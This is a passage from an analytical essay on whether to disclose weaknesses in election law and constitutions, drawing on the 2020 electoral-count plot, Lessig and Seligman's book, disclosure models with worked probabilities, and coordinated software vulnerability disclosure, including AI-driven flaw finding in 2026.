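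In the last three days before the count, Chesebro also sent articles to Eastman and to Boris Epshteyn, a Trump adviser. Talking Points Memo's *The Ideas Man*, which draws on documents that Chesebro gave to prosecutors in Michigan, quotes his recommendation of one article. He wrote that its author had sketched how Republicans could plausibly use the theory of the vice-president's power "to totally gum up the count".

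This is the clearest sign in either case that someone read published scholarship as a guide to abuse. But the article reached Eastman and Epshteyn late. Chesebro had already suggested the idea to a colleague on 8 December and to Jacob a day later, and had helped arrange the meetings of the unofficial electors on 14 December. When Epshteyn asked him on 12 December whether Pence had the final say, Chesebro cited George Washington's election, examples from the 1850s and a recent newspaper column by the law professor John Yoo.

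Chesebro later told the prosecutors that he had been educating Eastman and that Eastman had apparently never looked at basic articles on the subject. Eastman's email about Foley makes this account doubtful, and Chesebro was trying to avoid prosecution when he gave it.

Eastman also did some auditing himself. Talking Points Memo's *John Eastman And Colleagues Worked On 2020 Election Simulation* reports that he took part in a simulation of a disputed election weeks before he began advising the White House.

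The scholarship seems to have given the lawyers more respectability than new knowledge. Lessig, who once taught Eastman, made this point in an interview with O'Hehir (2024), *There's a real risk they get away with it*. He called the theory of the vice-president's power nonsense, but said that a lawyer advising a president, with three law review articles supporting the theory in front of him, will find it easy to believe "because you want to believe it". People usually fear that a published blueprint will give a plotter ideas, but a professor's reputation can also help a plotter who has to persuade officials.

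The plan persuaded some people, but not Jacob or Pence. Talking Points Memo reports that Chesebro "detected no enthusiasm" when he raised the idea with Jacob in December. On 5 January Jacob (2021), in *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals*, advised Pence that the plan would break several provisions of the act. Pence refused to go along with it. Like most failed coups, the plan failed because someone whose cooperation it needed would not give it.

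A more careful reading of the scholarship might have deterred the lawyers. Foley wrote on the Election Law Blog that Eastman's short memo left out the part of Foley's analysis about a stalled count. As The Volokh Conspiracy (2021) summarises his point, the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, could have halted the joint session until 20 January, when Pence's term ended, and would then have had a claim to act as president. When an audit describes the defender's replies as well as the plotter's moves, a plotter can see from it that he is likely to lose, but only if he reads and believes that part.

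Nobody can know what Eastman and Chesebro would have done if Foley, Kesavan and the others had published nothing. The gap was in the constitution's text, and politicians had argued over the vice-president's role during the crisis of 1876 and 1877, so they might well have arrived at the same plan. But they might have been less confident in it, or found it a few weeks too late. The same uncertainty applies to Thuringia, where the AfD has never disclosed how it prepared for the session of 26 September.

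A plotter who read an audit and gave up leaves nothing to study, which is also a problem with the records of coups. Documents can show who read what and when, but not how much the reading raised the plotters' chances. In the American case, they show that the plotters read the scholarship.

### The reform of 2022 and a book about what remained

Congress repaired the Electoral Count Act only after someone had tried to abuse it. The Electoral Count Reform Act of December 2022 confirms that the vice president's role in the count is purely ministerial. An objection to a state's votes now needs the support of a fifth of the members of each house, whereas previously one senator and one representative could force a debate. The law also makes it much clearer which certificate from each state counts, and lets candidates take disputes quickly to a federal court.

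Lessig thinks the reform left serious weaknesses and added a new one. He began working on the problem in the spring of 2020, when the legal scholar Matthew Seligman sent him a draft article on how someone could steal a presidential election. That autumn they taught a Harvard seminar in which students worked through possible strategies, and Lessig says three or four of them could clearly have been used in 2020. Trump's lawyers tried a different method, which Lessig considers the stupidest available. In February 2024 he and Seligman published *How to Steal a Presidential Election*, a book on seven such strategies.

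At a public event that autumn, Larry Schwartztol, a Harvard colleague of Lessig's who had worked on voting rights in the Biden White House, said that he was surely not the only person whose first reaction to the book was "Don't tell them how!" According to Harvard Law School, Lessig replied that he wanted to motivate people to fix the weaknesses. He said that the relevant laws were complicated and badly written, which had mattered little while politicians acted in good faith and reached the right answer anyway, but that the laws had to improve once nobody could rely on good faith.

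At an earlier discussion of the book at Harvard's Ash Center (2024), with Ian Bassin of the advocacy group Protect Democracy, one speaker gave a second reason: the people who would steal an election had spent four years preparing, so they would be less disorganised than in 2020.

That argument is hard to reconcile with another made at the same event. The speaker said that the country had been "somewhat saved" in 2020 because the effort was chaotic and those involved did not understand the best ways to manipulate the system. If ignorance was part of what stopped them, a book that explains better methods could supply the missing knowledge. The defence works only if they had already learned those methods by 2024, which neither the speaker nor the book can prove.

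The book's worst scenarios, however, rest on public law. Lessig and Seligman worry most about state legislatures that take the choice of electors away from voters, either by cancelling the popular vote or by telling electors to ignore it. The Constitution's text allows the first, and several legislatures appointed electors directly in the early republic. Lessig traces the second to a 2020 Supreme Court decision that allowed states to control how their electors vote, and he describes it as a new method that the justices had not intended to create. An election lawyer with hostile intent could have found this method by reading the decision, but the book makes it easier to find.

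The authors also published two repairs. They want Congress to refuse any vote that an elector casts on a legislature's orders against the election result, and every state to bind its electors to the popular vote unless the winning candidate dies. Telling only the custodians would have been a poor alternative, since the state legislatures that would pass the second repair are also the bodies that might abuse the power.

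Lessig and Seligman could still have left some things out. In their published extract, *Election theft 101*, they go beyond the legal question and draft the kind of speech a legislature might use to justify cancelling an election. This may help voters recognise such a speech. But no one needs it to draft a legal fix, and it is the most useful part of the extract for a politician who has the votes and lacks only an excuse.

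Lessig says the reform created a weakness, which he calls a "completely unforced error" by Congress. He uses Hawaii as an example. He believes that under the new law the state could not have sent Congress two sets of votes in 1961, so its votes would have gone to Nixon even though Nixon lost the recount. Someone could therefore try to change a result by delaying an honest recount until after the electors' deadline.

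If he is right, the repair removed a safeguard as well as a danger. Chesebro had used the Hawaiian precedent as cover for electors who had no claim to office, but it also protects a candidate who has won and cannot yet prove it. The simplest remedy is to move the electors' meeting later than mid-December, which would leave more time for recounts. A speaker at the Ash Center event said that Congress could do this immediately and that it would benefit anyone who did not want chaos.

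Schwartztol was less worried. He thought the new law's fast route through the federal courts could settle most disputes before Congress counted the votes, and that a would-be subverter had no "straight line" to follow. He agreed that the law raises hard questions that judges might have to answer very quickly.

The November 2024 election did not test either view. Trump won clearly, Kamala Harris conceded the next day, and in January 2025 she presided, as vice-president, over a count that nobody objected to. Congress had not yet moved the electors' meeting to a later date. Unless it does, the first real test of the weakness will come when a presidential election depends on a slow recount in a single state.

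## Can a weakness be repaired before it is used?

The fourth premise of the blueprint argument is that a plotter learns of a weakness while it is still open. If the custodian repairs it first, the finding can do little harm in that country. The danger of publishing therefore depends on how long a repair takes and whether publicity speeds it up.

### How long repairs take

The table gives one case for each kind of repair. The software case is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory.

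| Kind of repair | Warning | Repair | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | A Google researcher told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April 2014 | 7 April 2014 | Six days |
| Rule of procedure | The Verfassungsblog team warned Thuringia's parliament in April 2024 | 28 September 2024 | Five months |
| Statute | Foley warned about the Electoral Count Act in 2019 | December 2022 | About three years |
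| Constitutional amendment | Steinbeis warned about Germany's constitutional court in 2019 | December 2024 | About five years |

Four cases are too few to give a reliable average, and these four make repairs look quicker than they usually are, because the weakness was repaired in every one. By contrast, Section 44 of the Australian constitution is still unrepaired 45 years after the Senate committee's warning.

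Legal weaknesses tend to take longer to repair than software flaws, partly because legislative processes are lengthy, as Sadler and Sherburn argue, but also because a majority has to be ready to vote for the change. Thuringia's parliament needed only two days once it had that majority, while Congress took almost two years after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 to reform the Electoral Count Act.

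An amended statute binds every official in the country from the day it takes effect, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. Within days of the announcement of the Heartbleed software flaw, someone used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while the wartime slogan was that loose lips sink ships. In 2004, Peter Swire tried to explain how both could be right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises his article, he classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. A disclosure helps attackers if it alerts them to a weakness they would have missed, and it helps defenders if it teaches them how to fix the weakness or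 alerts more of them to it.

This gives four combinations, which Swire named. The examples in the table are not his.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public Domain: a presidential power that every lawyer knows about | Open Source: a gap in a published election law |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a gap in restricted army regulations | Information Sharing: a hidden fault in voting machines that hundreds of offices use |

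Swire then argued that software so often falls under Open Source because secrecy works best against a first attack. Hackers can easily attack a firewall or a mass-market program again and again, learning from each failure, so they soon discover whatever the defender was hiding. An army, by contrast, may face only one attack on a given base. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a comment from a technology policy centre at Princeton, summarises the point by saying that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

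By this test, secrecy should protect findings about troops better than findings about legal procedure. A colonel who tries to find out whether a garrison will obey an unlawful order may not get a second chance. But a party with seats in several regional parliaments can try an obstructive reading of the rules in one, lose in court, and return with a better argument in another. A president can declare a minor emergency and see how the judges respond.

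Swire also argued that disclosure does more good when the defenders are numerous, when there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to act. A defence ministry knows its commanders and can give them instructions. A constitution's defenders include opposition parties, judges, local officials and voters, and no one can brief all of them in secret.

The model sorts cases but cannot decide close ones. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) observed that its variables are ranked only as high or low, without numbers. It is also hard to rank how much disclosure helps defenders without knowing whether the custodian will act.

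### Deadlines and public pressure

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how the threat of disclosure affects the custodian, in this case a software vendor. In the model, a body acting in the public interest, such as the coordinator CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, sets a protected period during which the vendor can prepare a patch before the public learns of the flaw. The vendor then decides when to release the patch.

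Arora and colleagues found that a software vendor left alone usually releases a patch later than would be best for society, because hurrying costs the vendor money while its customers bear much of the damage from attacks. Disclosing the weakness before the patch is ready would increase that damage, and some of it would fall on the vendor, so an earlier disclosure deadline makes the vendor work faster. But if the deadline is too early, customers are exposed before a patch is ready. The researchers also found that giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

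A deadline can put similar pressure on a government that would be embarrassed to have ignored a warning. It has much less effect on a custodian who hopes to use the weakness, or on one who lacks the votes to repair it, as Thuringia's outgoing government did. The deadline also has to leave enough time for the repair. Ninety days may be enough to change a rule of procedure, but a country that amends its constitution by referendum could not meet that deadline even if every party supported the change.

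Some evidence from physical security suggests that publicity brings repairs. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. One of their examples is the American electricity grid, where many important substations relied on custom-built transformers that could take months to replace. Companies kept no spares because the transformers rarely failed in normal use. The industry and the Department of Homeland Security became serious about stockpiling only after many published articles had pointed out the danger.

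Another example concerns nuclear power plants. In 2003 the American regulator proposed a new standard for the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. The standard left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Shapiro and Siegel credit a series of public reports by Congress's audit office with helping to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter security.

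These examples show that publicity can work, but they don't show how often. Shapiro and Siegel also assume that the government aims to serve society's interests, which auditors cannot assume when the risk is a seizure of power. They expect publication to help less when a national government controls the target, because senior officials can order better protection. The same reasoning applies to command regulations if the senior officials are loyal.

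Publishing a weakness before it is repaired can also help attackers. The empirical study *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets.

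### A worked example

An invented example shows how to weigh these effects. Two years before an election, auditors find a gap in the rules for certifying the result. If they publish the finding, a plotter is certain to learn of it, but public pressure gives parliament a 60% chance of repairing the gap before the election. If they report it confidentially to a parliamentary committee, the chance of repair is only 25%. The plotter may still find the gap himself or learn of it through a leak, which has a 10% chance.

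The danger is that the plotter will know of a gap that is still open on election day. If the auditors publish, he is certain to know of the gap, so the danger equals the 40% chance that it is still open.

If they withhold the finding, the plotter learns of the gap only if someone leaks it or he finds it himself. Suppose he has a 30% chance of finding it himself. The chance that he remains ignorant is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, and the chance that he knows is 37%. The gap has a 75% chance of staying open, so the danger is 0.37 × 0.75, or about 28%. The table shows the same calculation for a plotter who is more likely to find the gap.

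| | Chance he knows | Chance the gap is open | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Withheld, 30% chance of rediscovery | 37% | 75% | About 28% |
| Withheld, 70% chance of rediscovery | 73% | 75% | About 55% |

Withholding is safer against the first plotter, and publishing is safer against the second. To find where the answer changes, let *k* be the chance that the plotter knows despite the secrecy, *P* the chance of repair if the auditors publish, and *W* the chance of repair if they withhold. Publishing leaves a danger of 1 − *P*, and withholding leaves a danger of *k*(1 − *W*). Publishing is therefore safer when

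*k* > (1 − *P*) / (1 − *W*).

The threshold here is 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. With a 10% chance of a leak, *k* reaches that level when the chance of rediscovery is about 48%.

The threshold depends heavily on the custodian. If the committee ignores every private report, *W* is zero and the threshold falls to 40%. If it repairs half of the weaknesses reported to it privately, the threshold rises to 80%. Once a private report is as likely as publication to bring a repair, publishing first cannot reduce the danger. An auditor therefore has a stronger argument for secrecy if the committee has a record of acting on private reports than if it left the auditor's last three unanswered.

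*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result by modeling software disclosure as a game between vendors, their users and a hacker. In the model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for flaws himself, which corresponds to a high *k*. AI models probably make it easier to search published law for flaws, which strengthens the case for publishing findings about it.

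### The assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation treats a leak and a rediscovery as independent events, but this assumption matters little here. If every leak reached a plotter who would have found the gap anyway, his chance of knowing about it would be 30% instead of 37%. If leaks reached him only when he would not have found it, the chance would be 40%, which is still below the threshold. For the second plotter, the same two cases give 70% and 80%, both above the threshold.

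The calculation also assumes that a repair is equally likely whether or not the plotter knows of the gap, and this assumption is less safe. A plotter inside the government might block the repair, which is easier while the public does not know about the gap. Suppose he could always stop the repair of a secret gap he knew of, but could not obstruct the repair of a published one. The danger from withholding at the lower rediscovery rate would then rise from 28% to 37%, close to the 40% from publishing. If he could also block the repair of a published gap, publishing would be far worse, because he would certainly know of the gap and it would stay open. But a leak that reached newspapers as well as the plotter would put pressure on parliament and make a repair more likely.

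There may also be more than one plotter. If three people search independently and each has a 30% chance of finding the gap, the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%. That favours publication if the aim is to prevent any plotter from knowing of an open gap. But publication would tell all three, including some who would never have looked, and three informed plotters may be more dangerous than one.

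A gap in certification is useful to a plotter only around an election, so in the example it matters only whether the gap is still open then. A gap in an emergency law can be useful on any day, so publishing it exposes the country until the repair takes effect. Even for elections, the 60% chance depends on having two years to act. Three weeks before polling day, parliament probably could not repair the gap in time, and the threshold would be close to 100%.

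Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but auditors need precision only when the case is close. In the example, they just need to judge whether the plotter's chance of learning of the gap anyway is above or below about one half.

### What warned defenders can do without a repair

A warning can help the defenders even if parliament has changed nothing. Lawyers can draft a court application in advance, officials can agree how to respond, and journalists can recognise the abuse when it begins. The AfD's opponents in Thuringia seem to have benefited from such preparation. The example omits this benefit, because in it an open gap is equally dangerous whether or not the defenders know of it.

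Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plotter who uses an open gap succeeds half the time against surprised defenders and a third of the time against defenders who have read the finding. At the lower rediscovery rate, publishing immediately gives a 13.3% chance of a successful seizure of power (0.40 × 1/3), and withholding gives a 13.9% chance (0.2775 × 1/2). This makes publishing slightly better than withholding, reversing the earlier result, and lowers the threshold for *k* from 53% to about 36%.

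Arora and colleagues studied a similar case in software, where some users can protect themselves with a workaround before the patch arrives. They concluded that workarounds favour a shorter protected period, but also found that they can increase the total harm, because users who protect themselves leave the others worse off. A large city's election office with its own lawyers might prepare well for a published weakness, and a plotter might then target a small county without lawyers.

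A warning helps most when the abuse takes time and needs other people's cooperation. A judge can act on it during a dispute over certifying an election that lasts for weeks. It helps less against troops who reach the broadcasting station before anyone can respond.

### When the repair reveals the weakness

Withholding a finding until the repair is complete does not always keep it secret, because the repair is often public. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed. Anyone can compare a bill with the law it would amend, and the bill's official notes usually explain what is wrong with the current law.

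Robert Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analysed this problem for terrorist targets. (He is not the Powell who compiled the data on coups.) A defender must decide how to protect its sites before the attacker chooses one, and only the defender knows how vulnerable they are. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the weakness to the attacker and so make an attack more likely.

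In a simple invented case, a ministry guards two arsenals. A raid on the second has a 30% chance of success. A raid on the first has a 60% chance if the arsenal has a hidden weakness and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A plotter thinks the weakness is 20% likely. As long as the ministry does nothing unusual, he gives a raid on the first a 28% chance (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%), so he prefers the second.

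Now suppose the weakness is real, and extra guards would cut the chance of a successful raid from 60% to 45%. The plotter sees the guards, works out why they are there, and attacks the first arsenal, because 45% is better than 30%. The ministry would have done better to leave the guards where they were. If the extra guards could cut the chance to 20%, the ministry should send them, because the plotter would still learn of the weakness but could no longer gain by exploiting it.

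Powell's general result is that secrecy usually matters more than protection when more vulnerable sites are harder to protect, meaning that each extra unit of spending achieves less there. The defender should then spend the same way however vulnerable the site is, so that the spending doesn't reveal the weakness. When more vulnerable sites are easier to protect, protecting them may matter more than hiding the weakness.

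Hiding the weakness also relies on the plotter not already knowing about it. If he did know, he would attack the unreinforced arsenal with a 60% chance of success. Even if guards cut that chance only to 45%, the ministry should send them if he is more than 50% likely to know.

A well-drafted amendment usually closes a gap completely, so what it reveals about the gap matters little once it is in force. The dangerous period is between the bill's publication and the day it takes effect. A parliament can change its own rules in an afternoon, but a referendum may require months of campaigning, during which supporters have to explain the gap to voters. If the voters then reject the amendment, the gap remains open and everyone knows about it. The worked example's figure for confidential reporting is slightly too low because some private reports lead to public bills that fail.

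Legislators can shorten the time between exposing a weakness and fixing it by making the new law take effect as soon as it passes. The law may still alert plotters in other countries or regions that have copied the old wording, so their parliaments need a warning. An army can avoid most of the problem by amending its restricted regulations without announcing it.

### Hiding one repair among many

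Powell advises spending the same way everywhere, and a legislature can also apply this advice by repairing many things at once. If an election bill makes fifty changes, a reader cannot tell from the bill alone which one prompted it. A plotter with time to study ten, chosen at random, has a one in five chance of picking the one that matters.

Bundling a repair with other amendments hides it only if the changes look alike. Forty-nine corrections to cross-references will not conceal a new limit on the power to postpone an election. The timing matters too, because a review that parliament holds every five years attracts less attention than an emergency bill. A plotter can also use an AI model to read all fifty changes in minutes and list what each might be meant to prevent. The plotter would still have to work out which suggestions were right, but bundling probably keeps the weakness hidden for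 weeks rather than years.

Bundling a repair with other changes has drawbacks. A bill with many changes gives opponents more to object to, and any delay leaves the important gap open for longer. Legislators who vote without knowing why a clause is there may also weaken it in a compromise. A government that wanted to seize power could use the same method to hide a harmful change among useful ones.

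A general rule avoids some of these difficulties. If a parliament decides that every emergency power will expire after 60 days unless legislators vote to renew it, the rule sets a time limit on the most dangerous power along with all the others. Legislators can debate the rule openly and understand what they are voting for without anyone naming the power that worried the auditors.

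## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software and how far it carries over

Someone who finds a flaw in software has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. An auditor who finds a weakness in an institution faces the same decision. Most large software companies and researchers now follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the public later, under an agreed or announced deadline.

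### From report to publication

The coordinator CERT/CC describes the procedure in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. Everyone involved keeps asking what to do with their knowledge of the vulnerability, who else needs to know what, and when, until there is nothing more to do and nobody else needs to be told.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 sets out how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and publish advice to users. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the steps in between, when vendors investigate and repair the flaw. CERT/CC adapted ISO/IEC 30111 in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The table follows that version and adds the vendor's acknowledgement.

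| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Finder | Describes the flaw, and how to reproduce it, to the vendor or a coordinator |
| Acknowledgement | Vendor | Replies that the report has arrived and names a contact |
| Confirmation | Vendor, sometimes a coordinator | Reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is |
| Repair | Vendor | Writes and tests a patch or finds a workaround, which the finder may check |
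| Publication | Vendor, finder or coordinator | Announces the flaw and the repair |
| Deployment | Owners of the affected machines | Install the patch |

The embargo is the period between the report of a flaw and its publication. CERT/CC defends embargoes by arguing that announcing a flaw without telling people how to deal with it can give attackers the advantage until a repair exists. An embargo is more likely to leak the longer it lasts and the more people it includes. There is usually a strong reason to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

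CERT/CC also advises participants to "presume benevolence" and assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably wants it fixed. Some vendors have instead threatened finders with lawsuits.

### The dispute behind the compromise

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The US government funded it after the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. In its first years it passed reports to vendors and generally published only once there was a fix. Researchers complained that vendors left flaws unfixed for months or years because no customer knew about them.

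From 1993, many researchers posted details of software flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that the people running the machines could protect themselves only if they knew too. They also thought nothing else would make vendors fix the flaws quickly.

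Vendors replied that full disclosure helped attackers who could never have found the flaws themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" and blamed published attack code for a series of damaging worms.

By 2000, a compromise was already emerging in which vendors got a period of secrecy and finders kept the power to end it. That year, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply to him, and CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed.

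A coordinator makes this bargain easier to keep. CERT/CC suggests using one when the finder lacks experience or time, when many vendors share a flaw, when the parties disagree, or when important infrastructure is at risk. The coordinator can find the right person at each vendor, check the report and arrange a common publication date. It can also publish if a vendor does nothing, which protects a finder who would rather not confront a large company alone.

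### Why finders set deadlines

The best-known disclosure deadlines come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2019) gave two reasons for them. First, attackers regularly find flaws before the team reports them, and the team cannot know whether this has happened with a given flaw. Second, a deadline gives vendors a clear incentive to repair flaws faster.

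Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which began in 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. Details of a flaw patched on day 47, for example, came out on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team normally published the details on day 90.

Project Zero replaced this policy in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), it now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero dropped the extra month because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy.

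The new date does not depend on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. Project Zero had often debated with vendors what counted as fixed, and it was now finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Nor does the date depend on severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes the team's view that severity affects the harm to users but not the likelihood that attackers will discover the flaw. That is debatable, since attackers presumably look hardest for the flaws most useful to them.

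Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadlines would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the flaws Project Zero had reported before more serious ones, and that some vendors might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the shorter deadlines.

Some finders set no deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open by default because OpenAI expected AI to find more complex flaws that take longer to repair. OpenAI kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest in disclosure. This arrangement puts much less pressure on a vendor that wants to delay than a fixed deadline would.

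### How AI strained the system in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

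The programme put defenders first, but Anthropic, a private company, chose them. Partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source programmers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). In October, it moved the partners into a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work.

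Anthropic and its partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the often unpaid programmers who maintain open-source software. The maintainers had patched 75 of those flaws, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

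Part of the gap was due to timing, since most of the reports were recent, but the backlog remained in November. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Over 3,000 of the reports had gone out without an independent check and may include false alarms, so maintainers have probably patched a somewhat higher share of the real flaws.

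Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, 94% of those they reviewed, but only 1,862 of these were among the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers. Some of the rest duplicated known flaws, but Anthropic says it held back many others because it lacked the capacity to report them. A finder who holds thousands of unreported flaws is an attractive target for thieves.

Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. Anthropic says they used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to not having to wait for volunteers. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

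Maintainers also had complaints. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. At GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, volunteers usually either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or missed the 90-day deadline, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*. GNOME therefore shortened the deadline to 30 days in August 2026. The man who had tracked its security reports since 2020 also announced that he would take no new ones after October, and nobody had yet agreed to replace him.

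Secrecy also became harder to keep. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023. Total submissions probably rose too, so this does not give a rate of rediscovery, but it fits the expectation that people using similar models find similar flaws. In autumn 2026, the security firm Calif had two embargoes fail in consecutive months. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, leaked first, then details of one in Java. The Java developers released fixes the same afternoon Calif announced the leak.

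Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with those reported in January 2027. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic said the old policies were based on the assumptions that repairs happen at human speed and that flaws are seldom rediscovered, and that "neither assumption holds today". Commenting on a similar change by Project Zero, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

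The finder must also be willing to enforce the deadline. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November, Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The extra time may have protected users, but a vendor that expects extensions has less reason to fix flaws quickly.

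### Proving possession without revealing the finding

A finder under embargo may later want to prove that they knew of a flaw on a certain date. Anthropic uses cryptographic commitments for this. It writes up a finding and runs the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string. Anthropic publishes the string immediately and the document after the embargo. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the strings match.

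Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what becomes public at each stage of disclosure. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, outsiders see only the string and a date. After the report, they also see the flaw's severity, and they learn the software's name when the disclosure period ends. The public list had 7,349 entries in early November.

A commitment does not prove that the finding is correct, or that the finder told the custodian. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the string first appeared, so a sceptic should rely on an independent copy of the list. A finder could also commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the one that came true, but a permanent list of all commitments makes this easier to spot.

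Auditors of institutions would need an extra precaution, because their findings are easier to guess. Suppose an auditor commits to a sentence in a standard form that names an article of the constitution and a type of weakness. With 150 articles and 20 types, there are only 3,000 possible sentences. A plotter could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a secret 128-bit random number to the sentence before hashing it, which raises the number of possibilities to about 10<sup>42</sup>, far too many to try.

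With that precaution, commitments would suit institutional audits well. If a government ignored a warning and someone then exploited the weakness, the auditor could prove the finding had existed beforehand. A dated receipt from the custodian would prove the government had received the finding.

Project Zero has tried a simpler way to show that a report exists. In a trial announced by Willis (2025), the team publicly discloses within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details. An auditor could similarly announce a finding about election law. But a short statute leaves little text to search, so even naming the law might help a plotter who has an AI model find the weakness.

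### When a government wants to keep the flaw

Intelligence agencies also look for software flaws, and they may prefer that nobody repairs them. The US government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means different agencies' interests in the decision. The White House published the current charter in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which tells the other agencies on a review board. These include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also departments with more interest in getting flaws fixed, such as Commerce and the Treasury. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for spying or law enforcement. Members try to agree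 and vote if they cannot. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government normally aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. Each year, the board reconsiders any flaw it has kept secret.

The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but outsiders cannot easily check how the board applies it. Agreements with outside suppliers can keep some flaws out of the process. An unclassified report on 2023 gave the number of flaws disclosed, 39, but not the number the government had kept secret.

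The danger of keeping flaws secret became plain in 2017. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March, reportedly after the NSA warned the company, and the group published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread to computers around the world, including those of British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

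A government that keeps a Windows flaw secret endangers its own citizens, because they use Windows too. That gives some of its agencies a reason to argue for getting the flaw fixed. A government that finds a gap in another country's election law has no such reason, since the gap does not exist in its own law. Auditors should therefore not count on foreign intelligence services to report the gaps they find.

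The process would also be a poor model for weaknesses in a government's own institutions, because every member of the review board ultimately answers to the president. Members can still disagree usefully about a flaw in Windows, but the president stands to gain from a flaw that would let him override an election. A credible board for reviewing such flaws would need members he cannot dismiss.

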